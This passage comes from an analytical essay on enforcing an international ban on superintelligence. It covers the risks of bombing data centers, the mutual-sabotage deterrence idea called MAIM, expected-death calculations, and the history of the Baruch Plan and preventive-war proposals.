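It is uncertain how far the nuclear record applies to AI. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* calls attacks on nuclear facilities relatively rare, and Braut-Hegghammer's brief counts only three targeted attacks before 2011, including the wartime sabotage of a heavy water plant in Norway. Other events, such as the Gulf War and Syria's civil war, also affected most of the outcomes. Most targets since 1945 were much weaker than their attackers. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear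 program during the Cold War but never did, and nobody has tried to destroy the main weapons program of a country that already had nuclear weapons.

A small country with imported chips and few experts would be in a position similar to Syria's, and a strike followed by an embargo might well end its project. China and the United States have the researchers, the money and, to differing degrees, the industry to start again. If Braut-Hegghammer's pattern holds for AI, a strike on either country would be the kind most likely to speed up the program it targeted.

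## Could enforcing the ban start a larger war?

The two countries most able to build superintelligence, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. A coalition would risk little by bombing a data center in a small country without allies, but such a country is unlikely to build superintelligence. The countries that might build it could retaliate by killing hundreds of millions of people, so critics conclude that a ban would be hardest to enforce against those countries.

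In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) credit nuclear deterrence with keeping the United States and the Soviet Union out of total war. If either side attacked, it could expect the other to destroy it in a second strike, using the weapons that survived. Nuclear weapons also give some protection to a country's other assets, including data centers. How much depends on whether potential attackers believe its government would start a nuclear war over an attack on a data center.

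### How a strike could lead to nuclear war

A government probably wouldn't respond to a strike on a data center by immediately using nuclear weapons, and China has promised since 1964 never to use them first. A war is more likely to grow in stages. If the United States bombed a data center deep inside China, its aircraft would probably have to destroy radars and air defenses along the way, and Chinese commanders could not be sure that their missile silos weren't the next target. China might bomb American data centers in return, or the bases the aircraft came from. A government that feared losing its nuclear weapons might then use them while it still could.

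Recent fighting suggests that attacks on nuclear powers often don't lead to nuclear war. India and Pakistan attacked each other's air bases in May 2025, and Ukrainian drones destroyed some of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers the following month, but nobody used a nuclear weapon. These are only a few cases, though, and none involved an attempt to shut down a program that the target's leaders considered vital to their country's future. The Intercept (2026) calls Iran's 2026 attack on Amazon's data centers the first deliberate attack on private data centers in military history. But the war had already begun, so the attack is even weaker evidence of how a nuclear power would react to a strike in peacetime.

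### When would a strike save lives?

Suppose a government wants only to minimize expected deaths, that is, the number of deaths in each outcome multiplied by its probability. It should bomb a data center only if

(chance the strike works) × (chance the site would otherwise yield superintelligence) × (chance that superintelligence would be fatal) × (lives lost)

is greater than

(chance the strike leads to nuclear war) × (lives lost in that war).

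About 8.2 billion people are alive today. Suppose that a nuclear war would kill 5 billion of them, roughly what Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 for a full war between the United States and Russia, mostly through famine. Suppose also that the strike has a 50% chance of working and a 2% chance of leading to nuclear war. Nobody knows the real values of these two chances. With these numbers, the strike would cause 100 million expected deaths through nuclear war. The deaths it would prevent depend on the other two chances:

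| Chance the site would yield superintelligence | Chance that would kill everyone | Expected deaths prevented | More than 100 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 41 million | No |
| 2% | 95% | 78 million | No |
| 20% | 50% | 410 million | Yes |
| 20% | 95% | 779 million | Yes |

In this example, the decision depends on how likely the government thinks the site is to produce a superintelligence. Someone who is 95% sure that superintelligence would kill everyone should still not attack a site with only a 2% chance of producing one, while someone who puts the danger at 50% should attack if the site's chance is 20%. Most of the public argument about air strikes has been about the odds of extinction, but a government would also need good evidence about the site.

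Such evidence would be hard to get. In the earlier example of 1,000 suspicious buildings, only about a fifth of the buildings spies flagged hid an illegal cluster. Many illegal clusters could train only models smaller than today's, so even 2% may be too high for a typical flagged building.

The risk of war also depends on the target. If bombing China carried a 10% chance of nuclear war, the expected deaths from war would rise to 500 million, and a strike would be justified only in the case shown in the table's bottom row. If bombing a small country carried a 1 in 10,000 chance, the expected deaths would fall to 500,000. A government that put the danger of superintelligence at 50% could then justify attacking a site with about a 1 in 4,000 chance of producing it. A coalition that followed this rule would attack weak countries on very little evidence but would need much stronger evidence to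 attack a nuclear power.

### Problems with adding up the dead

In these calculations, a strike "works" only if it prevents superintelligence for good, but most past attacks on weapons programs at best delayed them. If a coalition needed ten strikes to get the same 50% chance of success, and each carried a 2% risk of nuclear war, the chance of at least one nuclear war would be 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. The expected death toll would be about 915 million, more than the strikes would prevent even in the bottom row.

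People who count future generations get very different answers. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could rebuild, but extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later. If a trillion people might have been born, a strike would be worthwhile whenever the product of the two chances in the table exceeded about 1 in 5,000. A government could then justify bombing almost any large cluster. Some people would accept that conclusion, while others would see it as a reason to distrust calculations in which one outcome is so bad that a tiny probability of it settles the answer. A nuclear war might also ruin civilization permanently, which would weaken the case for attacking.

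The calculation also leaves out the benefits of a superintelligence that does what people want. A government that expected one to cure most diseases would have to count the lives lost by stopping it. Many people also think that killing is worse than failing to prevent deaths, especially when the victims never agreed to bear the risk. A leader who already wanted to attack could easily choose numbers that justified it.

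### Sabotage without a treaty

Rival governments might attack each other's AI projects even without a ban. Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who has since joined Meta, made this argument in March 2025. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. According to Delaney's summary in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, great powers will fear for their survival if a rival alone develops superintelligence, so they will use force to prevent it. A government that knows this has a reason to hold back from developing superintelligence alone.

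The three men described a ladder of measures:

1. Spies find out what a rival's project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly interfere with training, so that the finished model performs badly.
3. Open cyberattacks disable a data center's cooling or a nearby power plant.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data center.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They thought bombing would probably be unnecessary because the milder measures would do.

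A ban would stop much more than MAIM would. Under MIRI's draft, any unauthorized training run above 10^24 FLOP is a violation, whatever its purpose. Under MAIM, companies could keep training much larger models, and a rival government would intervene only to stop a bid for dominance. The main warning sign would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research that produces their successors. In its simplest form, MAIM also needs no treaty, because each government decides for itself when a rival has gone too far.

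Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that more stable versions of MAIM would include inspections and enforcement. They hope MAIM can prevent a reckless race for some years, until governments build something better. It could therefore develop into an agreement somewhat like MIRI's, though with looser limits. Nuclear deterrence rests on a threat to retaliate after an attack. A country practicing MAIM would instead act before its rival had attacked anyone, so it would not need to survive a first strike or prove who had sabotaged its own projects.

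### Would rivals see the danger in time?

MAIM's critics doubt that it would be stable. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney object that AI development has unclear red lines and is hard to observe. In *Refining MAIM*, MIRI accepts the general picture of rival powers threatening each other, but doubts that sabotage could reliably stop a project and makes a similar complaint about red lines. A company might, for example, gradually increase the share of its research done by AI from half to nearly all, and satellite photographs would not show the change.

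Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line can work without being exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested that line by taking down the American power grid. This answer is reasonable for attacks, which are obvious once they happen, but less convincing for research inside a company, which a rival might not notice.

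AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments would find it harder to watch each other's progress than MAIM's supporters admit. Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's draft, worries that recursion could take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. Nobody has observed a full recursion, so both estimates are guesses, but the difference matters because a government that expected to have only a week would have to attack before recursion started.

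A government might also strike early because a later strike is less likely to work. Suppose a strike today has a 70% chance of success. In six months the government will know whether the project will produce superintelligence, but by then the developer will have buried its chips and copied its model, and a strike will have only a 30% chance. With the estimates in the table's bottom row (20% and 95%), the government would save about 990 million expected lives on balance by attacking now, and about 450 million by waiting and attacking only if the project proved dangerous. With the top row's estimates (2% and 50%), it would lose about 43 million by attacking now and save about 23 million by waiting. Waiting is therefore better for a government that is mildly worried, but a badly frightened one has reason to act on incomplete evidence.

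Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility could provoke early or mistaken attacks. They blame the race to superintelligence for this danger, and argue that MAIM reduces it by encouraging governments to talk, allow inspections, and escalate in steps. They also want governments not to protect AI projects from sabotage in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. A country that has already been attacked may not show this restraint. After Iran's strikes, officials in the UAE began considering underground data centers.

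### Would the threat deter anyone?

Hendrycks and Khoja also respond to Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who argue that a country would be about as badly off if it stopped its AI program as if it lost the program to sabotage. On this view, a government might as well race, because even if sabotage succeeded 70% of the time, it would still have a 30% chance of winning, compared with none if it stopped.

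Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still make racing slower and more expensive, because the government would have to spend heavily to protect its project. Rivals could also reserve their harshest threats for the riskiest methods. This seems like a good answer, because a government that gave up recursion would lose much less than Rehman and colleagues suggest. It could keep its data centers and go on training models by other means. The answer is less helpful to supporters of a full ban, because they would ask a holdout to give up frontier training altogether.

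They even say that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war. They admit that few people see it that way today, but expect attitudes to change as governments understand the danger. Until then, a country whose data center was sabotaged would probably consider itself attacked.

### Jacob Stokes on stopping China

Some American strategists are considering how to stop China from developing advanced AI while the United States continues developing it. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is imminent or already exists. It considers four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, only one has it, and both have it. Stokes says these phases may be hard to tell apart if nobody can observe when AGI arrives. A government that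 meant to prevent AGI might then attack a country that already had it.

Stokes wants American officials to rehearse a crisis in which China is close to AGI, so that they can work out when and how to intervene. He also recommends diplomatic channels with China, and preparations to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. In passages quoted by TechRadar, he says sabotage by cyberattack "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", a risk he considers greatest with missiles and bombs. He wants the government to consider bombing Chinese data centers, even before China has AGI, while weighing the risk of a general war. TechRadar's headline overstates this position as a call to bomb them. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called it extremely reckless to attack data centers over what they might do in the future.

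Stokes also doubts that AGI would automatically make either country dominant. A government would still have to turn AGI into wealth, weapons or influence at a reasonable cost, and might fail. If he is right, a country that falls behind could catch up later, so it has less reason to sabotage the leader's project. That weakens the case for MAIM, but it doesn't rebut Yudkowsky's argument, because he fears extinction more than Chinese dominance.

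*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an angry editorial in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, compares using force against civilian infrastructure to terrorism and points out that China and the United States are both nuclear powers. It also warns that any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grid could be the next "strategic threat". The editorial is not government policy, but its view of the proposal as an attempt to preserve American supremacy is largely correct. A coalition enforcing a ban would have to convince Beijing that it had a different aim. The most persuasive evidence would be that American companies had already stopped their own large training runs.

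*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends the less aggressive approach of making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing defenses against rivals' AI-enabled military power, without trying to slow AI progress. Rivals would have less reason to go to war over this than over an attack on their data centers. But the strategy would be of little use to someone who expects the first superintelligence to kill everyone, whoever builds it.

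### Do clear rules make war less likely?

Proponents of a ban reply that war is more likely when governments misread each other. Yudkowsky wanted the threat made publicly so that no holdout would think the coalition was bluffing. Under MIRI's draft, members would also know in advance what counts as a violation, how long an accused government has to explain itself, and which penalties normally come before force.

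A fixed limit on training is a much clearer red line than the start of recursive self-improvement. Inspectors could show that a training run had passed 10^24 FLOP without working out how much of the research was automated. The ban therefore avoids one of the main weaknesses that MIRI sees in MAIM, at least where inspectors have access.

Other governments also have to believe the threat. Few people would expect Washington to risk war with China over a model trained with a five-hundredth of the computation used for Grok 4. If China broke the limit slightly and nothing happened, its leaders might doubt that Washington would respond to a larger violation either. In 2012 Barack Obama warned that the use of chemical weapons in Syria would cross a red line. Syria's government used them the following year, and Obama did not bomb it, although the threat helped produce a deal under which Syria gave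 up its declared stock. A clear rule can lead to a settlement without a strike, but it can also make a leader choose between attacking and looking weak.

Proponents can also object that not striking risks war too, since governments may fight over AI anyway. If leaving the data center alone still meant a 1.5% chance of nuclear war, a strike with a 2% chance would add only half a percentage point, or 25 million expected deaths, and even the 41 million in the table's top row would justify it. This correction is valid, but nobody has good evidence for a figure like 1.5%, and a change this small reverses the result.

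Agreed rules would be least useful against a country that never accepted them, because it might understand exactly what the coalition would attack and still think the threat illegitimate. The rules would be more useful between the United States and China, which would have written them together and could ask each other about a suspicious site before anyone planned an attack. According to CNAS, the two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Such a channel could help prevent a mistaken strike whether or not either government accepts a ban.

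## What became of similar plans for the atomic bomb?

In 1946, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated in the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission but could not agree on how to control the atomic bomb. Meanwhile, some scientists and writers called for a world government, and some generals and intellectuals wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. None of these plans was carried out. Even so, no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, which would have surprised many of the people involved.

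### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

In January 1946 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee led by his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study international control of atomic energy. The committee gave the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, was their leading scientist.

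Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously concluded in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that outlawing atomic weapons and relying on inspectors to enforce the ban offered no prospect of security. Making fuel for a power plant and making explosive for a bomb involve much the same steps, so an inspector would have to judge what a government meant to do with the product. A single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to question its staff regardless of rank. Only able scientists could do this work, since inspectors cannot look for a type of factory they have never heard of, but such scientists would find it too dreary to want the job. Governments that suspected each other would also have a reason to cheat first.

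So the five proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, rather than national governments, own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could produce material for bombs. Governments and companies could still do research and generate power under license. The plan depended on uranium being the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. If only the Authority could mine it, any other mining would break the rules, whatever its purpose, and would give other governments an early and unmistakable warning.

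The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* also planned for the Authority's collapse by proposing to spread its plants and stockpiles among several countries. The consultants acknowledged that a United Nations guard could do little to stop a government from seizing the plants on its own soil, but other governments would then have similar plants on theirs, so all would start the arms race roughly level. The plan therefore relied on warning and balance rather than punishment. Los Alamos National Laboratory likewise describes enforcement under the report as based on transparency and cooperative security.

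The plan had at least two serious gaps. It rested partly on the hope that the Authority could "denature" reactor fuel by adding a substance that would make it useless for bombs without a great deal of further work. Other scientists correctly called this impractical as soon as the report came out. The report also left open when the United States would stop making bombs, as Acheson's committee pointed out in its covering letter. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, signed the letter but had a very different plan in mind. In a memorandum that January, he had written that a ruthlessly realistic America would destroy the ability of any country that was not a firm ally to make atomic weapons.

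### What Bernard Baruch added

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and rewrote parts of the plan. On 14 June 1946 he told the Commission that it had to choose "World Peace or World Destruction".

Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, kept the international authority but wanted "condign punishments" (that is, fitting ones) for anyone who broke the rules. He listed five offenses:

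- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally
- possessing or separating material suitable for one
- seizing the Authority's property
- willfully interfering with its work
- running a dangerous project without its license.

The UN Charter gave each of the five great powers a veto over punishments, which they still have. Baruch wanted no veto for these offenses. He argued that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate. He didn't say what the punishment would be, but Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, think it included the possibility of atomic attack.

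The veto probably mattered less than either side claimed, though it became the center of the public argument. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the only sanction that counted was war, and the others could go to war without a Security Council vote. Many delegates also disliked the clause removing the veto, and Time reported that they were privately calling it "unrealistic" soon after Baruch finished speaking.

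Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a plan that reversed the order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, all of which were American, and then discuss safeguards.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants | An international authority | An international authority, with more room for private mining | Each government |
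| When America gives up its bombs | At a later stage, left open | Once the controls are working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| What happens to violators | Other governments get early warning and hold similar plants | Swift and certain punishment, with no veto | Each country punishes its own citizens, and the veto stays |

On 30 December 1946 the Commission adopted a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none. Kihss (1946) wrote in the New York Herald Tribune that the Soviet Union and Poland had abstained and that Gromyko was expected to oppose the report in the Security Council. Debate continued into 1948, but according to OSTI, a US Energy Department office, the plan was already dead by early 1947.

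### Why did the talks fail?

Some historians attribute the Baruch Plan's failure mainly to Stalin. In August 1945 he had committed himself to building a bomb, and he was determined to keep foreign inspectors out. Soviet scientists started their first reactor on 25 December 1946, five days before the vote on the plan. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would certainly not have given up his own bomb. Papers from Stalin's archive, which the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* introduces, support a slightly weaker claim. The Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* describes Stalin and his foreign minister as following the negotiations closely, though not necessarily thinking an agreement possible or desirable.

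Others blame the American terms. Baruch wanted a survey of the world's uranium as a first step, so the Soviet Union would have revealed its deposits while the United States went on making bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviets held only two cards, American ignorance of their uranium and of their scientific progress, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. The US Navy also tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 studies, cites the researcher Benjamin Boudreaux and his colleagues for this side of the debate. They think Moscow rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

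A third explanation is that inspections thorough enough to convince the United States that the Soviet Union had no secret program would also have revealed targets for American bombers. This explanation would apply to almost any two rivals. The United States would not give up the bomb without such inspections, because it had sent most of its army home and was relying on the bomb to balance Soviet troops in Europe.

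Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that several of these causes would each have been enough. That seems only partly right to me, because the Soviet evidence is thin, as they admit, and nobody offered Stalin a plan that required both sides to give something up at the start.

They also list changes that might have made agreement possible, all of them large, such as Stalin dying in 1945 or the two powers being roughly equal in strength. Clearer thinking in Washington would probably not have been enough.

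### One world or none

Albert Einstein thought control of atomic energy alone was too modest a goal. In the Atlantic Monthly of November 1945, he proposed that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union form a world government and give it the bomb and power over all military matters. He suggested that the Soviets write the first draft of its constitution, since they were the only one of the three that didn't have the secret of the bomb. He admitted that he feared the tyranny of a world government, but he feared another war more.

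In *One World or None*, a best-selling collection that American atomic scientists published in March 1946, Einstein argued that states will prepare for war as long as they have to provide for their own security, and that those preparations help bring war about. He thought only a supranational body with a monopoly of military force could end this cycle. Walter Lippmann added in his chapter that laws binding individuals can be enforced by arrest, whereas laws binding governments can be enforced only by war.

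The idea of a world federation had more support than one might now expect. In 1949, more than a hundred members of the US House of Representatives, including John F. Kennedy and Gerald Ford, sponsored a resolution to make it an aim of American policy.

The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr gave the best-known answer that year in his essay "The Illusion of World Government". Federalists liked to cite the American Constitution, but Niebuhr replied that the thirteen states had already fought a war together and shared a language and much of their law. He argued that people obey a government mainly because they already belong to a community that accepts it, and that police cannot make up for the lack of one. A world state would therefore need the trust it was supposed to create. Federalists hoped that fear of the bomb would take the place of that trust. Niebuhr thought a common enemy could unite nations,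 but he knew of none that had united because they feared each other.

The objection is strong but not quite conclusive, because institutions sometimes do build trust. In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting French and German coal and steel under a joint authority so that neither country could arm against the other. The plan worked, and the European Union grew out of it. But West Germany was a defeated country, and both it and France relied on American protection and feared the Soviet Union, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union no longer had a common enemy.

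In 1947 Einstein proposed that if the Soviets refused to join a world government, other countries should form a partial one without them and let them join later. Four Soviet scientists replied in an open letter that a world government would be a cover for American capitalism. Einstein insisted that the partial government must not become an alliance against the Soviet Union, but Soviet leaders would very likely have seen it as one.

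### Bertrand Russell's ultimatum

The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for opposing the First World War, also wanted a world government, and for about three years he was willing to threaten war to get it. His position changed with the audience and the date:

- In October 1945 he wrote that if the Soviet Union had time to consider joining an American-led confederation and still refused, war would be justified.
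- In 1946 he wanted to press Moscow to join an international government even at the risk of war, but was fairly sure it would give in.
- In December 1947 he proposed an alliance strong enough to tell the Soviets to join or fight. He still thought they would probably join.
- In May 1948 he told an American correspondent, Walter Marseille, that he did not expect them to yield without war. He thought the war might ruin western Europe for centuries and would still be worth fighting.

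In November 1948 Russell spoke at Westminster School in London, and newspapers reported that he had called for an atomic war. Zaidi and Dafoe quote an audience member who remembered him concluding that America had to launch a nuclear attack before the Soviets had the bomb. Russell wrote to The Times that he had not urged immediate war, only that the democracies should be ready to use force and should say so plainly. The listener may have remembered the argument as more extreme than it was, but Russell's letter to Marseille shows that he was prepared for the threat to fail.

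In 1953 Russell denied that he had supported preventive war and called the story a Communist invention. Marseille's letter appeared in print the following year, and in a BBC interview in 1959 Russell admitted that the charge was true. He explained that he had hoped the Soviets would accept the Baruch Plan under pressure, and that nobody can make a threat without being prepared to have the bluff called. He also said he had forgotten ever holding the view. By then he was leading the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, and he saw no contradiction, because a war against a country with no atomic bombs is very different from a war between two nuclear powers.

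### Von Neumann, Matthews and Anderson

Like Russell, some generals favored force. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, they included Henry Arnold, who had contributed a chapter to *One World or None*, and Curtis LeMay. In 1949 George Eliot, a military analyst, proposed that the United States give the Soviet Union a choice between accepting the Baruch Plan and having its atomic plants attacked with atomic bombs.

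The most quoted remark from the period is by John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory: "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" It comes from Clay Blair's obituary of him in Life magazine of 25 February 1957. Blair dated the remark to 1950 but did not say who had heard it. The exact words are therefore secondhand, but the sentiment is probably genuine, because other accounts agree that von Neumann favored preventive war.

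By 1950 the Soviet Union had tested a bomb and the United States was fighting in Korea. On 25 August the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, told a crowd in Boston that Americans should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace", which would make them the first "aggressors for peace". The State Department disowned the speech at once, and Truman reprimanded him. Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, told a reporter that he could break up Russia's five "A-bomb nests" in a week if ordered to, and that he thought he could explain to Christ that he had saved civilization. The Air Force suspended him a week after Matthews's speech.

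Matthews kept his post for almost another year and then became ambassador to Ireland, while Anderson retired within months. Truman evidently could accept a subordinate who favored preventive war, but he would not let officials recommend it in public. On 1 September he told the country on the radio that such a war was a weapon of dictators.

### Why Truman rejected preventive war

Truman's advisers had already considered the idea in NSC-68, a secret policy paper of April 1950 written mainly by Paul Nitze of the State Department. Nitze and his colleagues compared four courses: carrying on as before, withdrawing from the world, going to war, and rapidly building up the strength of the United States and its allies. They chose the last. They gave both practical and moral reasons for rejecting war:

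- An atomic attack would do great damage but would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender.
- Soviet armies could still overrun most of Europe and Asia, and the war would be long.
- Many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and so would many allies.
- Even a victory would leave the United States with the job of building a stable world order, which the manner of the victory would make harder.

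NSC-68 rejected preventive force but accepted pre-emptive force. If a Soviet attack was clearly on its way, American forces were to strike before it landed if they could.

The practical reasons not to attack had been even stronger while only the United States had the bomb. It owned 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 in 1948, and American planners knew too little about Soviet atomic plants to choose targets. Zaidi and Dafoe roughly estimate that a war would have killed millions of Soviet citizens and hundreds of thousands or even millions of people in allied countries. Overconfidence also made an attack seem less necessary. One American war plan assumed that the monopoly would last until 1956. If officials had known in 1948 that the first Soviet test was a year away, more of them might have listened to the generals.

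Truman's successor, Dwight Eisenhower, returned to the idea in a 1953 memorandum. He wondered whether duty to future generations might require America to start a war at the best moment. His administration later rejected the policy too.

### How good were the forecasts?

The scientists predicted the technology rather well. In *One World or None*, the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated that a determined country could build a bomb in about five years, and the Soviet Union did it in four. But many of them also thought that mankind had to choose between a world authority and ruin, and so far neither has come about. Lilienthal was among those who changed their minds. Zaidi's *Technological Internationalism and World Order* reports his later view that he and other experts had misunderstood what atomic energy would become.

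The people who proposed these plans underestimated how well deterrence would work and could not foresee how lucky the world would be. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine under American depth charges apparently wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm.

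The great powers also reached a limited agreement. Ireland began pressing the United Nations for an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958. China tested a bomb in 1964, and by then Washington and Moscow agreed that other countries, West Germany above all, should not have the bomb. They submitted identical draft treaties in 1967, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return they would get help with civilian nuclear power, and the five recognized nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

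This was much less than Baruch had wanted. The nuclear powers kept their weapons, governments kept their own reactors, and inspectors did roughly the job that Oppenheimer and the other consultants had thought hopeless. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today. The treaty is probably part of the reason, along with American promises to defend allies who might otherwise have built their own bombs.

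### Did the world choose well, or was it lucky?

It is tempting to conclude that the world authority was unnecessary and that Russell was wrong. But 77 years without a nuclear war since the first Soviet test are weaker evidence than they look. If the chance of such a war is the same every year, the probability of avoiding one for 77 years is (1 − p)^77, where p is the yearly chance:

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 77 years without one |
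|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 2% | 21% |
| 5% | 2% |

The record makes a yearly risk of 5% hard to believe, but it is easily consistent with 1%. At 1% a year, the chance of war over the following 77 years is more than half.

Survivorship bias weakens the evidence further. People who study only the aircraft that return from a raid will underestimate the danger, and people can look back on a long nuclear peace only if they are alive to do it. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the yearly risk was 0.1% or 2%. Taken at face value, the record should raise their confidence in the lower figure from 50% to about 81%. But if a nuclear war would have killed everyone, all observers would see a clean record whichever figure was right, so on one common way of reasoning their confidence should stay at 50%. If two people in five would have survived, the same reasoning gives about 71%.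 Philosophers dispute this method, but few would say survivors can ignore the problem.

Near misses are more useful as evidence about the risk of nuclear war, since they leave witnesses. The cases of Arkhipov and Petrov suggest that the risk was not tiny, although nobody can say how likely a different officer would have been to fire, or what would have followed.

Russell's plan was still unsound, even though it did not require certainty about a later war. If a preventive war had killed 10 million people and a later nuclear war would have killed 500 million, a 2% chance of averting the later one would have made the expected deaths equal. But the attack had to remove the danger for good, and in 1948 the United States had neither the bombs nor the intelligence to be confident of that. Britain, France and China would also have had to accept American control or become the next targets.

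### What later writers take from this for AI

Writers on AI draw different lessons from Baruch's failure. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* concludes that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when it would be in humanity's interest, and calls for agreements that make it easier to do so. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), a blog post about superintelligence, concludes that a single powerful monopoly may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. Boudreaux and colleagues warn that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Hatz describes work by Emery-Xu and colleagues, who want to revive the idea of international control because new technologies may need something equally ambitious.

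All of them are generalizing from one case, and Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied it most closely, caution against treating its outcome as a rule. They also say AI differs in that private companies develop most of it, it already matters to the whole economy, and its dangers are harder to picture than a destroyed city. Negotiators in 1946 failed to reach an agreement even though they had seen photographs of Hiroshima.

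One of these differences affects whether AI could have the same third outcome. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that nuclear weapons stop adding much to a country's security once it can retaliate after any attack, but that AI has no obvious point at which more of it stops being an advantage. Boudreaux and colleagues think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers had reached that kind of stalemate. If AI has no such point, the leading countries may never become secure enough to make a similar bargain.

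## Who would enforce it: one power, a coalition or the Security Council?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no enforcement body of its own. If IAEA inspectors catch a country cheating, the agency reports it to the UN Security Council, and what follows depends on which governments care and what they can do. A ban on superintelligence would have the same problem, and it would be harder to enforce because the two countries it most needs to restrain are also the two most powerful.

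There are four main candidates to enforce a ban. The Security Council could order every state to comply. The United States could impose the ban as the dominant power. The United States and China could impose it together, as MIRI proposes. Or a group of middle powers, meaning rich or populous countries that are not superpowers, could use their markets and factories as leverage.

The enforcer would need enough power to make any unwilling government stop, including those of the United States and China. Other countries would have to accept its authority, at least grudgingly. It would also have to act before a dangerous training run finished, perhaps within weeks.

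### The Security Council

On paper, the Security Council is the obvious enforcer. Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets it order sanctions or authorize force against threats to peace, and those threats need not come from an enemy. In 2014 it called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. If it took the same view of large training runs, it could order all 193 UN members to stop them, including any that had refused to sign MIRI's agreement.

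The Council has made general rules of this kind before. In April 2004, a few months after the exposure of a smuggling network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, which had sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, it unanimously passed Resolution 1540. This requires every state to:

- give no help to non-state groups that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- pass and enforce laws against such activity
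- guard dangerous materials and control their export.

Most Council resolutions deal with one country or conflict, but this one set permanent rules for nearly every country. Some governments complained that fifteen countries were legislating for the rest of the world.

An AI version of Resolution 1540 might require every state to register its chip clusters and stop companies from training above a limit. That would suit an industry in which private firms do most of the work. But the resolution defines a non-state actor as one not acting under the lawful authority of any state. If the Council copied that definition, a company with a government license or a defense contract would presumably fall outside the rule. The resolution also did not limit the great powers' own weapons, which is probably one reason they could all vote for it. It came with no penalties. A committee collects reports and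 offers help, but many countries still have gaps in their laws.

The model for action against a single offender would be Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions on North Korea in October 2006. The Security Council passed it only five days after North Korea's first nuclear test. But North Korea had announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Council imposed nuclear sanctions only after the test. A similar delay with superintelligence would mean acting after somebody had built it.

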